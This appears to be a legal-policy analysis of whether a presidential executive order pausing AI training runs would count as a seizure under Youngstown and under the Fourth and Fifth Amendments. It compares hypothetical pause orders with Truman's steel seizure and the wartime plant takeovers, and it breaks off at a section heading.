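# Whether an Executive Order to Pause AI Training Counts as a Seizure

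## What the question asks and what "seizure" can mean

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the steel mills in the United States before a strike could shut them. The steel companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no power to issue the order. Lawyers still usually begin with that case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when they ask what a president may do to a private business without Congress.

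Suppose a president orders an artificial intelligence (AI) company to stop training a new model. Unlike Truman, who took the mills, this president does not take over the company. The company keeps its buildings, chips, staff and half-trained model, and may do anything with them except continue the training. Does the order still count as a seizure, and does its legality depend on the answer?

Whether an order to pause AI training counts as a seizure does not settle whether the order is lawful. A president needs some source of legal power for any order that binds a private company, whether or not it affects anyone's possession of property, and the government routinely seizes property lawfully. American lawyers also use the word "seizure" for three different things, each with its own legal consequences. The question has some practical urgency because the federal government sent directives to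 AI companies in 2026.

### Where an executive order gets its force

An executive order is a written directive from the President. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, which analyzes law and policy for Congress. Presidents tend to address these orders to federal officials. Truman's went to the Secretary of Commerce, who then issued his own orders to the companies, and a pause order would probably reach AI companies the same way. A president could also call the document a proclamation or a memorandum, and Richards finds no clear difference in substance between the forms.

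An executive order has legal effect only if the President draws on a power that the Constitution grants or that Congress has delegated. Truman relied on his constitutional role as Commander in Chief to desegregate the armed forces in 1948. In April 2020, President Donald Trump acted to keep meat and poultry plants running under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president steer some industrial production for national defense. In his opinion for the Court in the steel case (reproduced on FindLaw), Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself."

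Statutory authority is power granted by Congress, while inherent power is power a president claims directly from the Constitution, without a statute. To weigh claims of inherent power, courts usually use three categories from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case. Jackson considered the President's power strongest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress wants.

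Executive orders are also easy to undo. The President who signed one can revoke it, and so, generally, can a successor.

### What stopping a training run does

An AI model of the kind at issue here consists largely of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. Thousands of specialized chips process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the weights slightly at each step to improve the model's predictions. This often takes weeks or months. The long initial stage is called pretraining, and shorter stages follow in which developers shape the model's behavior. The developer may then offer the model through its own servers, where it can later switch off access, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall the copies.

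Halting a training run does not usually destroy it. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which contain the weights and the other information the software needs to continue. After a stop, they can normally load the latest checkpoint and resume, losing only the work done since it was saved. In much of heavy industry, by contrast, an abrupt shutdown can damage the plant.

During a pause, the developer keeps paying for idle chips as they age. The larger loss is time. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If that is right, a three-month halt could erase a company's whole lead over its nearest rival, even though the company gets back every weight and chip intact.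 A legal test based only on whether the owner still has the property will miss most of this harm.

### Three legal senses of the word

Truman's order is the model of a *possessory seizure*, in which the government takes possession or legal control of a business and operates it. The order, which the Truman Library publishes as *Executive Order 10340*, directed the Secretary to take possession of the plants and to run them or arrange for others to run them. It left the existing managers in place, subject to the Secretary's instructions. Possession here therefore depends on who has the final say over the business, and the government need not replace the managers. After the steel case, a president needs a statute that authorizes taking a business this way.

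A *Fourth Amendment seizure* is much broader. The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures, and most of the case law concerns police work. The Supreme Court defined the seizure of property in *United States v. Bradley J. Jacobsen and Donna Marie Jacobsen* (1984) as "some meaningful interference with an individual's possessory interests in that property." The government can seize property without operating it, as when an officer carries off a suitcase. In *United States v. Coleman England, Jr.* (1992), a dispute over packages that the authorities had held back before searching them, the Ninth Circuit repeated that there is no seizure without such interference.

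If the government does seize property in this sense, it must act reasonably, and it often needs a warrant from a judge. Many seizures meet these conditions, and in *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992) the Supreme Court expected numerous repossessions and similar seizures to be found reasonable. The amendment also applies outside criminal investigations. FindLaw's *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Property* describes the Court's 1967 ruling that building inspectors need a warrant if the occupant objects to their entry. That ruling concerned searches rather than seizures, but it shows that the amendment can apply to a regulator with no interest in prosecuting anyone.

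The third sense comes from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation." A *taking* can be an open appropriation, as when the government condemns land for a highway, or an action the government never called a taking. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) describes how an owner may sue on the ground that officials have in effect already taken the property, either by physically occupying it or by regulating it so heavily that the rule amounts to an appropriation. If the owner wins, the government must pay compensation, but the clause does not forbid the act itself.

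Lawyers can pursue these three inquiries separately, and much of the loose argument about pause orders comes from confusing them. If Congress passed a law that plainly let the President halt training runs, the President would have the authority to do so, but the government might still owe the developer money. Likewise, an offer to pay in full does not give a president a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. The government made a similar argument in 1952, when it said that the courts should not block the steel order, partly because the companies could recover compensation later if the seizure turned out to be unlawful. Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for property that officials had taken unlawfully.

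### Three hypothetical orders

Orders to pause training can differ in ways that matter to a court, so this report uses the three hypothetical orders below as examples. Each applies to the same imaginary developer, which pays $5 million a day for computing under a contract it cannot cancel. The examples don't specify which statute, if any, the President cites.

**Order 1**, a pause order, bans every training run above a stated compute threshold for 90 days, including runs already under way. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. The developer has to halt its largest run, but it keeps the checkpoint and may continue smaller runs, research and customer service. Its computing bill for the 90 days is $450 million, which is the most that idle computing could cost it. The loss would be smaller if it found other work for the chips. The developer would have owed the $450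 million even without the order, but the order prevents it from using that money as planned.

A pause order could set its threshold by capability instead of compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level come into being. Capability is closer to what worries people, but a developer learns what a model can do only during and after training. An order that people must obey on the day it issues needs a threshold they can apply right away, and a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts.

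**Order 2**, a withholding order, bars the developer from releasing one named model until the Secretary of Commerce approves, and sets no deadline for the decision. Training is over, so the order stops no run and the developer can use the chips for other work. The developer keeps the finished weights and may study them or use them internally. It loses the sales it cannot make until the Secretary approves. It also still pays its daily computing bill, but that cost is a poor measure of the harm here.

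**Order 3** places a federal official inside the company with power to stop training runs. Of the three orders, it is the closest to what Truman did, because it gives the government a say in how the business operates. It could also be the cheapest, since nothing stops when the official arrives and the developer may never lose any money on wasted computing. If the official halts the main run for ten days, however, it costs the developer 50 million dollars.

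How the orders rank in severity depends on whether they are judged by money or by control. Order 1 has the largest visible cost but does not interfere with management, while Order 3 interferes with management directly and may cost nothing. The three legal senses of seizure also weigh money and control differently.

### An ordered pause and a chosen one

Companies also pause training voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His two main reasons were to improve the security around the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how far its behavior matches what people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He would extend the delay if progress on safety by January did not satisfy the company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its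 latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The delay covered only the pretraining of one model and did not extend to the rest of the company's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) pointed out. Customers kept access to the existing models, and Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

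Anthropic's delay and Order 1 have a similar practical effect, since both stop a large run that would have happened in November, but they have almost nothing in common legally. The limits on presidential power, the Fourth Amendment and the Fifth Amendment all restrain the government, and Anthropic's decision involved no government act. The company chose the date and scope of the delay, could plan around it, and kept the right to change its mind. Under Order 1, the government sets the date, possibly in the middle of a developer's run.

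A pause can be unwelcome and still be chosen in this legal sense. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that a security breach had forced his company to pause its own training. No official compelled the company to pause.

A company that chooses to pause has no seizure to challenge in court, but critics dislike leaving that choice to companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Amodei does not want to leave the matter to companies either. He rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable," but he calls for legislation that would block the training or deployment of models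 past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a pause would be compulsory and authorized by Congress, and the President in the three hypotheticals may lack that authorization.

The same contrast applies to outsiders working inside a company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access much like an employee's, and Amodei describes that commitment as voluntary and unilateral. The official in Order 3 comes uninvited and can shut down a run. Some cases fall between these two. A company might admit an official, or postpone a run, because someone in the White House has let it know that an order will follow if it refuses. The company has formally consented, but whether a court would treat that as a free choice depends on how specific the threat was and whether the government had the power to carry it out.

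## Telling possession from restriction: Truman's steel order as the measure

Truman's steel order gave the government possession of the mills but changed little about how they operated. The same managers ran them, and the same companies sold the steel. Order 1, the 90-day pause, has almost the opposite effect. It leaves the developer in charge of everything it owns but stops its most important work. Comparing the two orders requires determining what the government acquired in 1952.

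### The wage dispute and the strike deadline

On November 1, 1951, the United Steelworkers of America told the steel companies that it wanted better pay and working conditions in the contract to replace the one expiring on December 31. The talks made no progress. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that dealt with pay during the Korean War, and the union postponed its strike while the board held hearings. In March 1952 the board recommended terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected, according to the government's *Brief for Petitioner* in the Supreme Court.

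Prices were a large part of the dispute. ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* recounts that the companies wanted to charge more for steel to cover any rise in wages, but the Office of Price Stabilization cut back the price increases they asked for, and the talks stalled. The government was already deeply involved in the dispute before the seizure because it controlled the companies' steel prices.

On April 4 the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. The mills began to close, and crews banked the furnaces so that they burned low. Truman signed his order on April 8, and Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer took possession at midnight, one minute before the strike. The union called off the strike at once. The mills then ran at full scale until April 29, when a district judge ruled against the government.

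### The order clause by clause

Black attached the text of Executive Order 10340 to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The order has a preamble followed by seven clauses. In the preamble, Truman wrote that nearly all weapons and the atomic energy program needed steel, and that a stoppage would add to the danger facing troops in Korea.

Clause 1 gave Sawyer the two central powers, to take possession of the listed companies' property and to operate it, and let him decide how much of it national defense required. Clause 2 let him work through any public or private persons he chose. Clause 3 put him in charge of the terms of employment, which the two sides had been fighting over, so he could settle the wage dispute himself.

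The next two clauses conditionally gave much of this back. Clause 4 provided that the managements "shall continue their functions," including collecting and paying out money in their companies' names. Under clause 5, the companies kept their existing rights and obligations and could pay dividends to shareholders and interest to lenders. Both clauses begin by allowing the Secretary to decide otherwise, so the managers kept their authority only as long as he allowed it.

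Clause 6 required Sawyer to return each plant once he judged that government operation was no longer needed for national defense and had reason to believe the plant would run effectively afterward. Clause 7 let him issue further regulations and delegate his powers.

At first Sawyer used these powers lightly. His telegram to the company presidents, which appears among the lower-court papers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952), appointed each of them "Operating Manager for the United States" and asked for acknowledgment by return wire. Each president was to fly the American flag, post a notice of possession, keep separate books for the period of government operation, and otherwise carry on as before. Sawyer left out the companies' coal and metal mines and some of their railroads.

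The government later argued in court that the companies had suffered no irreparable injury because the seizure had left their management in control. In the same filing, it defended the President's power to take possession of the companies. These positions are consistent only if possession depends on who has the final say.

The companies' evidence of harm supports the same conclusion. Walter Watson, a vice president of Youngstown Sheet and Tube, warned of leaked trade secrets, damaged relations with customers and bad orders from officials who had never run a steel plant. He swore his affidavit on April 8, so these were mostly predictions. Two weeks later Herman Spoerer, the company's director of industrial relations, described a more concrete harm. He swore that Sawyer had in effect announced that he would soon raise wages and make the company pay from its own funds, which Spoerer believed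 would cost it millions of dollars a year. The company could not recover the money from its workers, and Sawyer was not rich enough to repay it himself. A company that must pay a wage it has refused to agree to has lost control of an important part of its business, even if the same managers stay in place.

### Two wartime seizures

Truman's seizure had many precedents, and Sawyer's arrangement with the steel presidents was an ordinary way to run a seized business. During the Second World War the government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), an official history, explains that in most of the Army's seizures the company cooperated and ran the business as the Army's agent. In one order to the Navy, Roosevelt required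 that managements keep their functions "to the maximum degree possible."

The takeover of North American Aviation in June 1941 was more direct. Workers had struck at the company's plant in Inglewood, California, which made military aircraft for the government. In *Executive Order 8773* (1941), Roosevelt directed the Secretary of War to take possession of the plant, operate it through people he chose, and employ the workers he needed to produce the aircraft. The Secretary would settle the company's compensation in later orders, and the President would decide when private operation could safely resume. According to a wire report, *Army Takes Over Plant*, the Army's commander in the area soon telegraphed that the strike was "broken wide open." A second order, *North American Aviation, Inc. Executive order* (1941), directed the Secretary to give up the plant on July 2, just over three weeks after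 he had taken it.

Sewell Avery, chairman of the mail-order and retail company Montgomery Ward, refused to follow the orders of the National War Labor Board, which handled wartime labor disputes. In April 1944 Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9438* (1944) directed the Secretary of Commerce to take over the company's Chicago facilities and run them on the board's terms. The Secretary could also exercise any of the company's contractual rights. He had to end the seizure within sixty days of finding that the facilities had regained their earlier efficiency.

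Who occupies the building is an unreliable guide to who possesses the business. When Avery refused to leave his office, soldiers carried him out, but he went on managing most of the company's affairs by telephone, Waxman and Weitzman write, and the government withdrew in less than two weeks. The steel presidents of 1952 kept their jobs but lost the final say over their companies.

In December 1944 the government moved against Montgomery Ward again, this time using the Army to seize properties in nine cities. When the management again refused to cooperate, the Army impounded company records and dismissed store managers and senior supervisors, as Fairchild and Grossman describe. In January 1945 a federal judge ruled in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945) that the President had no power to take the properties, but the Army stayed while the government appealed, and an appeals court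 later reversed the ruling. Possession is partly a question of fact, so the government can possess property that it had no authority to take.

### Five markers of possession

These seizures suggest five questions to ask about any presidential order. They are a working checklist rather than a legal test, and some matter more than others.

The most important question is who holds legal control, meaning whose decision stands if the managers and the government disagree. In 1952 it was Sawyer's, on any subject he chose to take up. It also helps to ask who directs the staff, and on whose behalf. In his first order, Sawyer declared that the companies' managers and employees "are serving the Government of the United States," although most of them took their daily instructions from the same people as before.

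Income and losses are less clear signs of possession. A wartime order, *Executive Order 9552*, let the Secretary of War pay certain back wages only from the seized plants' net operating income, so the government used the businesses' earnings to carry out its labor policy. But Truman's order allowed the steel companies to keep paying dividends. Even largely nominal possession can raise the question of who bears the losses, as it did in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, a 1951 case about a seized coal mine.

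Possession also differs from restriction in who may use the property. A government that takes possession of a business can run it for its own purposes, as Sawyer did when he took the mills "for operation by the United States," while one that only restricts the owner gains no use of the property.

The last marker is who decides when the arrangement ends. The President or a cabinet secretary decided in all three seizures, but regulators also decide when to lift their rules, so this marker proves little alone. Whether the government will have anything to hand back is more telling. An agency that lifts a ban has nothing to return, whereas Sawyer had to return possession and operation of each plant.

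| Marker | Truman's order | Order 1: 90-day pause | Order 2: withheld model | Order 3: official inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds legal control? | The Secretary, on any subject he takes up | The developer, except over runs above the threshold | The developer, except over the release of one model | The developer, but the official can stop training runs |
| Who directs the staff? | The same managers, now acting for the United States | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless the official begins to give instructions |
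| Who receives income and bears losses? | The companies at first, subject to the Secretary's orders | The developer, including up to $450 million in idle computing | The developer, including the lost sales | The developer, including $50 million if a halt lasts ten days |
| Who may use the property? | The United States, through the companies | The developer, for anything except large runs | The developer, for study and internal use | The developer, for any run the official does not stop |
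| Who decides when it ends? | The Secretary | The order sets a limit of 90 days | The Secretary of Commerce, with no deadline | The official, for each halt |

By these markers, Order 1 is clearly a restriction. It bars the developer from one use of its chips for a fixed period and gives the government no use of them. It could still be unlawful, because the justices' main objection in 1952 was that the president was making policy without Congress, and that objection can apply to a ban too.

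Order 2 resembles Truman's mainly in that it has no end date. The developer could wait years, but the government still would not have the model. If the order also required the developer to copy the weights to a federal server, or to run the model for an agency, the government would gain use of the property, and the comparison with Truman's 1952 order would be much stronger.

### When the official starts to run the company

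Order 3 is harder to classify because much depends on what the official does. An official who only reads logs and attends meetings controls nothing, but one who can stop a training run can veto one kind of decision. That makes the order something like Order 1, with a person in place of the compute threshold. The developer still chooses what to train, whom to hire and how to spend its money.

However, an official can use a veto over training runs to control other decisions. Suppose the official stops the main run and says it may resume once the company moves fifty engineers to safety testing and replaces its head of training. The official has formally only stopped a run but is in practice choosing staff, and a developer paying for idle chips has a strong reason to give in.

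Sawyer's position in 1952 was similar in that he had left almost everything to the managers and was preparing to intervene only on wages. But the steel presidents had no right under the order to refuse him on any subject. Although it would be expensive, the developer under Order 3 could reject the demand, accept the halt and argue in court that the official had no authority over hiring.

If the order's text gave the official power to direct engineers, approve spending or require a run to continue, the developer would lose even that choice. Its managers would then hold their authority on much the same terms as the steel presidents did, and the order would amount to possession of at least the training operation. This would be true even if the order described the official as an observer or left the chief executive in place.

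### Commanding production and forbidding it

Truman wanted the mills to make steel, while a president who pauses AI training wants the developer to stop making something. That difference alone does not make Truman's order a seizure and the pause a restriction.

Commands to produce will tend to lead to possession more often than bans do, because a government can usually enforce a ban by threatening penalties. To keep a plant running when its owners and workers cannot agree, somebody must have the authority to set wages and give orders, and taking possession supplies that authority.

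Still, a government can command production without taking possession. The 1940 draft law let the government order munitions from a manufacturer and seize the plant if the manufacturer refused to supply them, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained in the Montgomery Ward case. A manufacturer that complied was producing under compulsion, but it kept its plant. A government can also take possession of a business and stop its production, as it would if soldiers locked a data center, sent the staff home and kept the keys.

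Even the wartime seizures were not always meant to secure output. When the Army took over the Salem leather tanneries in 1943, some of the leather was going into pocketbooks. According to Fairchild and Grossman, an Army labor official wrote privately that the government "doesn't care about the production of these plants as such." He thought it wanted the tanneries open to enforce its policy against wartime strikes. Roosevelt's *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties* cites both the need for uninterrupted war production and the company's defiance of wartime labor policy.

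The distinction matters more for the harm an order does. The steel companies lost the final say over wages but went on making and selling steel. Under Order 1 the developer keeps its authority but has to stop the work, so an order that takes no possession can easily cost a company more than one that does.

A ban can also turn into a command if it leaves the owner only one thing to do. A stricter version of Order 1 might prohibit every use of the developer's chips except projects on a federal list, and that list might contain only the government's own work. The developer would still own the chips and its staff would still run them, but the government would have gained the use of the chips, much as it gained the use of the mills in 1952, through an order written entirely as a prohibition. Order 1 is far from this because it bans only the largest runs.

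## Deciding whether a restriction needs a statute: the steel opinions one by one

Order 1 leaves the developer in possession of everything it owns, so a president defending it would say that the steel case doesn't apply. Whether that defense works depends on why Truman lost. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, with Chief Justice Fred Vinson and Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton dissenting. The six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Black wrote the opinion of the Court. Justices Felix Frankfurter, William O. Douglas, Robert Jackson and Harold Burton joined it but also wrote their own opinions, while Tom Clark agreed only with the result. Some of the six justices' reasons assume that the government has taken the mills and so have little force against an order that takes nothing, but others apply to Order 1 almost unchanged.

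### Black: the President had made a law

Black began by looking for a statute. Two laws let the President take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. It complained that the seizure procedure in one of the laws, the Defense Production Act, was too slow and complicated for the emergency.

Turning to the Constitution, Black held that the Commander in Chief has no power to take private property in order to keep labor disputes from stopping production. That was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers." The President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not authorize the seizure either, because a duty to carry out laws does not include a power to make them.

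Black thought Truman's order looked like a law. It opened with reasons for a policy, as many statutes do, set out the policy as "rules of conduct to be followed," and authorized an official to issue further rules. Congress could have adopted the same policy but had not. As examples of what Congress may do in this field, Black listed authorizing the taking of property and three things that involve no taking: regulating relations between employers and employees, writing rules for settling labor disputes, and fixing wages.

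Order 1 fits this description better than Truman's order did. Truman named particular companies and told a cabinet secretary to take them over. Order 1 sets a threshold and bars everyone from crossing it for 90 days, which is how a legislature would write a ban. If the Commerce Department then issued guidance on how to count compute across several data centers, it would be doing the further rulemaking that Black also objected to.

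Part of his opinion is narrower. The passage on the Commander in Chief concerns labor disputes and possession of property, so a president who believed that a training run endangered national security could fairly say that Black never considered such a case. That president would still have to explain where the power to write the rule came from. Federal agencies constantly write binding rules, but they do it under statutes, and Black objected that Truman had carried out his own policy rather than one from Congress.

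### Douglas: only Congress can pay

Douglas agreed that the President had legislated, but most of his own argument concerns money. He wrote that when the government takes over a plant to settle a labor dispute, even for a week, it condemns the property, meaning that it takes it for public use and owes the owner compensation. The President cannot raise revenue, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress. Douglas concluded that only the branch that can pay for a seizure can authorize one, or legalize one the President has already carried out.

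Douglas's argument applies only if the government takes something. Order 1 could leave the developer with $450 million of idle computing, but the government does not normally compensate people for the cost of obeying a rule. If a court found that the pause amounted to a taking, the argument would apply, because the President would have committed money that only Congress can raise.

He also observed that laws need penalties, whether fines, imprisonment or the seizure of property, and that deciding penalties should apply is itself a legislative act. This is an immediate problem for a president who issues Order 1 without a statute. Federal courts punish only the crimes that Congress has defined, so a developer that kept training would not commit a crime simply by disobeying the President. The government could ask a judge for an injunction, but the judge would ask which law the developer was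 breaking. The government could instead send people to cut the power or lock the data center, but that would be much closer to taking possession.

### Frankfurter: Congress had kept the power for itself

Frankfurter tried to decide as little as possible. He left open what a president could do if Congress had never legislated on the subject, and whether a president could order a seizure "only for a short, explicitly temporary period" that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

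Frankfurter based his conclusion on how Congress had legislated on executive seizures. Since 1916 it had authorized them at least sixteen times, always with limits. Some of the laws expired after a fixed period or applied only in a defined emergency. Others let the President act only after an owner had refused to fill government orders. Frankfurter inferred that Congress thought seizure too drastic a power to grant without safeguards.

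Frankfurter gave the most weight to what Congress did in 1947. After strikes in the coal and telephone industries, Congress debated what the government should do when a stoppage threatened the whole country. The House rejected, by more than three to one, an amendment that would have let the President seize an industry to protect public health and security. The Taft-Hartley Act, passed that year, set up a slower procedure. The President could appoint a board of inquiry and then have the Attorney General ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. If that failed, he had to report to Congress. Frankfurter treated this history as equivalent to an explicit ban. He paraphrased Congress as telling the President "You may not seize" and inviting him to ask for the power if he thought he needed it.

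Frankfurter also considered whether Truman could rely on the practice of earlier presidents. In his view, a long, unbroken practice that Congress knows about and does not question can help show what the Constitution's phrase "executive Power" means. His example was a 1915 case, *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.*, which concerned presidents temporarily closing public land to private claims. They had done so 252 times in 80 years. Frankfurter counted three seizures in circumstances like Truman's, all in the second half of 1941.

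Much of this is irrelevant to a pause order, because the 1947 vote was about seizing plants to stop strikes, and Order 1 does neither. A court could still use Frankfurter's method and ask what Congress has granted and withheld on dangerous technology. It should be careful about the evidence, because Frankfurter had a recorded vote against the power and an enacted alternative to it. Congress's mere failure to pass an AI bill would be much weaker evidence that it meant to withhold the power.

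His argument from practice does not help the president. AI training is too recent for presidents to have an 80-year record of unchallenged orders halting it. The oil case also concerned government-owned land, whereas the developer's chips are private property.

### Jackson: three categories of presidential power

Jackson had once made the government's argument himself, when he defended the 1941 takeover of North American Aviation as Roosevelt's Attorney General. Vinson quoted him at length in the dissent. Jackson answered that he would not let his "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge. He also thought the 1941 case was different because the company was under contract to supply the government and had all but consented to the takeover.

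Justice Jackson described his categories as a "somewhat over-simplified grouping" of practical situations. They rest on the idea that a president's power rises or falls depending on what Congress has done.

In the first category, Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The President then has all of his own power plus all that Congress can delegate to him. Courts strongly presume that he acted lawfully, and a challenger carries a heavy burden. If the President still loses, it is usually because the federal government as a whole lacks the power. A pause order authorized by a clear statute would fall in this category.

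In Jackson's second category, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The President can rely only on his own independent powers, but Jackson saw a "zone of twilight" in which the President and Congress may share authority, or it may be unclear who has it. If Congress does nothing, it may in practice invite the President to act. Jackson offered no rule for these cases and expected the outcome to depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on legal theory.

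In Justice Jackson's third category, the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same subject. A court can uphold his action only by finding that Congress may not act on the matter at all. That finding is nearly impossible when the matter is the regulation of a large domestic industry, because Congress routinely regulates such industries.

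Jackson then placed Truman's order in the third category. He ruled out the first because the government had conceded that no statute authorized the order. He ruled out the second because Congress had already dealt with the seizure of private property in three statutes, and Truman had followed none of them.

Jackson sorted the President's act without asking how severe it was or who ended up in possession. The same sorting applies to Order 1. That the order takes no property matters only indirectly, by changing which statutes a court would look at. If Congress has said nothing about halting computation, the order falls into the second category. If Congress has prescribed some other way to deal with dangerous models, it may fall into the third.

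Congress has passed at least one relevant statute, the Defense Production Act. Lawfare points out that the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training activities, in an order since rescinded. The order relied on the part of the act that lets the government gather information. A power to demand a report about a training run does not include a power to stop the run. A developer might also argue that Congress deliberately stopped at disclosure, but that would be hard to prove without anything like the 1947 vote.

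Jackson's categories gained admirers slowly. *The Untold Story of Robert H. Jackson's Youngstown Concurrence* (*Journal of Supreme Court History*, 2025) traces some of his thinking to a Justice Department memo and describes the opinion's influence during the Watergate scandal. One critic, Bellia (2002), objects in *Executive Power in Youngstown's Shadows* to the idea that presidential power fluctuates. She argues that the Constitution either grants a power or does not, and that Congress cannot create one by staying silent. On her view, a president whose order falls into the second category still has to name the constitutional power behind it.

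*Revisiting Youngstown* instead challenges Jackson's assumption that a valid statute always wins where the powers of Congress and the Commander in Chief overlap. The article finds five other rules that American law uses for overlapping powers elsewhere. If a court adopted one of them, a president might sometimes prevail even in Jackson's third category, but he would first have to show that halting a private training run is within the Commander in Chief's power.

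### Jackson on the Commander in Chief at home

The government argued that because Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he could seize the steel mills needed to supply them. Jackson doubted this and found the argument alarming, because it would let a president enlarge his control over the country's internal affairs simply by sending its armed forces abroad.

Jackson pointed out that the Constitution makes Congress responsible for raising and supporting armies, and that it does not make the President Commander in Chief "of the country, its industries and its inhabitants." He also cited the Third Amendment, under which the government may not lodge soldiers in private homes, even in wartime, except in a manner prescribed by law. Jackson saw little reason to think a president could take a steel mill without a law when he needed one to lodge soldiers in a home during a war.

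Jackson would allow the President "the widest latitude of interpretation" in using military power abroad, but none in using it at home over a lawful dispute between companies and their workers rather than a rebellion.

A president defending Order 1 would try to place it on the outward side of this line, perhaps by saying that a hostile government was about to steal the model. But the order restricts what all American companies may do with computers in American buildings, including any companies that no foreign government has targeted. The president could reasonably reply that Jackson was describing a labor dispute and did not say what he would think of a danger that was neither a rebellion nor a quarrel over wages.

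The Constitution requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Jackson read these clauses together to mean that the government has authority only as far as there is law, and that private people have a right that it go no further. Training a large model is lawful unless some law forbids it, so a developer could use this argument against a pause order without claiming that anyone had touched its property.

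### Burton and Clark: Congress had provided another way

Burton concluded that Truman could not seize the mills because Congress had already prescribed procedures for this kind of emergency and had left seizure out. Truman had chosen not to use the Taft-Hartley Act, which described the steel dispute almost exactly, and had sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board instead. Either procedure was lawful, but neither gave him the power to seize the mills.

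As Truman's Attorney General, Clark told a Senate committee in 1949 that the President's inherent power in national emergencies was "exceedingly great." He still believed something like that in 1952, but he voted against Truman because of an 1804 case, *Little v. Barreme*. During a conflict with France, Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. On the President's instructions, the Navy captured a ship sailing from one. The Court held the capture unlawful because Congress had said how the President was to act and he could not act differently.

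In a footnote, Clark showed how easily Truman might have complied with the Selective Service Act of 1948, which let the government place compulsory orders for defense materials and seize a plant that failed to fill them. Under a similar procedure in the First World War, the government served a compulsory order on a company in McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, on September 13, 1918, and seized the company the same day.

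Both opinions depend on whether Congress has laid down a procedure for the problem at hand, not on possession as such. Order 1 would fail this test if Congress had already set out by statute how the President should deal with dangerous AI systems and he ignored it.

If there is no such statute, Clark's opinion helps the president most. Clark thought that where Congress has prescribed nothing, the president's power to act "depends upon the gravity of the situation confronting the nation." Burton's opinion helps less, because he said only that the steel dispute was not comparable to an imminent invasion or a threatened attack, and declined to say what a president could do in such a case.

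Order 1 doesn't fit either opening well because it stops every run above the threshold for 90 days, whether or not anyone has evidence against a particular model. An order would come much closer to what Clark and Burton had in mind if it halted one run for a week because officials had found intruders copying the weights to prepare an attack.

### Vinson: holding things in place until Congress acts

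Vinson thought the majority had ignored the facts. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the Korean War began, and had created a program to hold down prices. Sworn statements from the government showed how much the military program depended on steel. For one type of steel, 35 percent of all production went into ammunition, and most of that ammunition went to Korea. Truman took the mills to avoid both a strike, which would have wrecked the military program, and a large price increase for the steel companies, which would have wrecked the price program.

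In Vinson's view, Truman was executing the laws. Vinson compared the seizure to a stay, which a court issues to keep matters as they are until it can rule. Truman reported to Congress the morning after the seizure and again twelve days later, and promised to accept whatever it decided, but Congress did nothing. Vinson mocked the majority for a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which a president facing disaster may only send Congress a message recommending action.

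Supporters of a pause could use part of this reasoning to argue that a pause preserves Congress's choice, because Congress can no longer prevent the harm once a developer has trained a dangerous model and its weights have leaked. Order 1 is also easier to undo than many emergency measures.

But Vinson was defending the use of emergency power to carry out programs that Congress had already enacted. He wrote that the case did not involve a president who had relied only on his own idea of the public good. A president who pauses AI training because he finds it too risky, without pointing to any law that the pause protects, is close to that kind of president. Even the dissent therefore gives Order 1 only conditional support.

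It is also unclear whether the comparison with a stay favors the president or the developer. Truman kept the steel industry operating as it had been. Order 1 interrupts work already under way, so the developer could argue that the president changed the status quo rather than preserved it.

### How much of Black's opinion the other justices accepted

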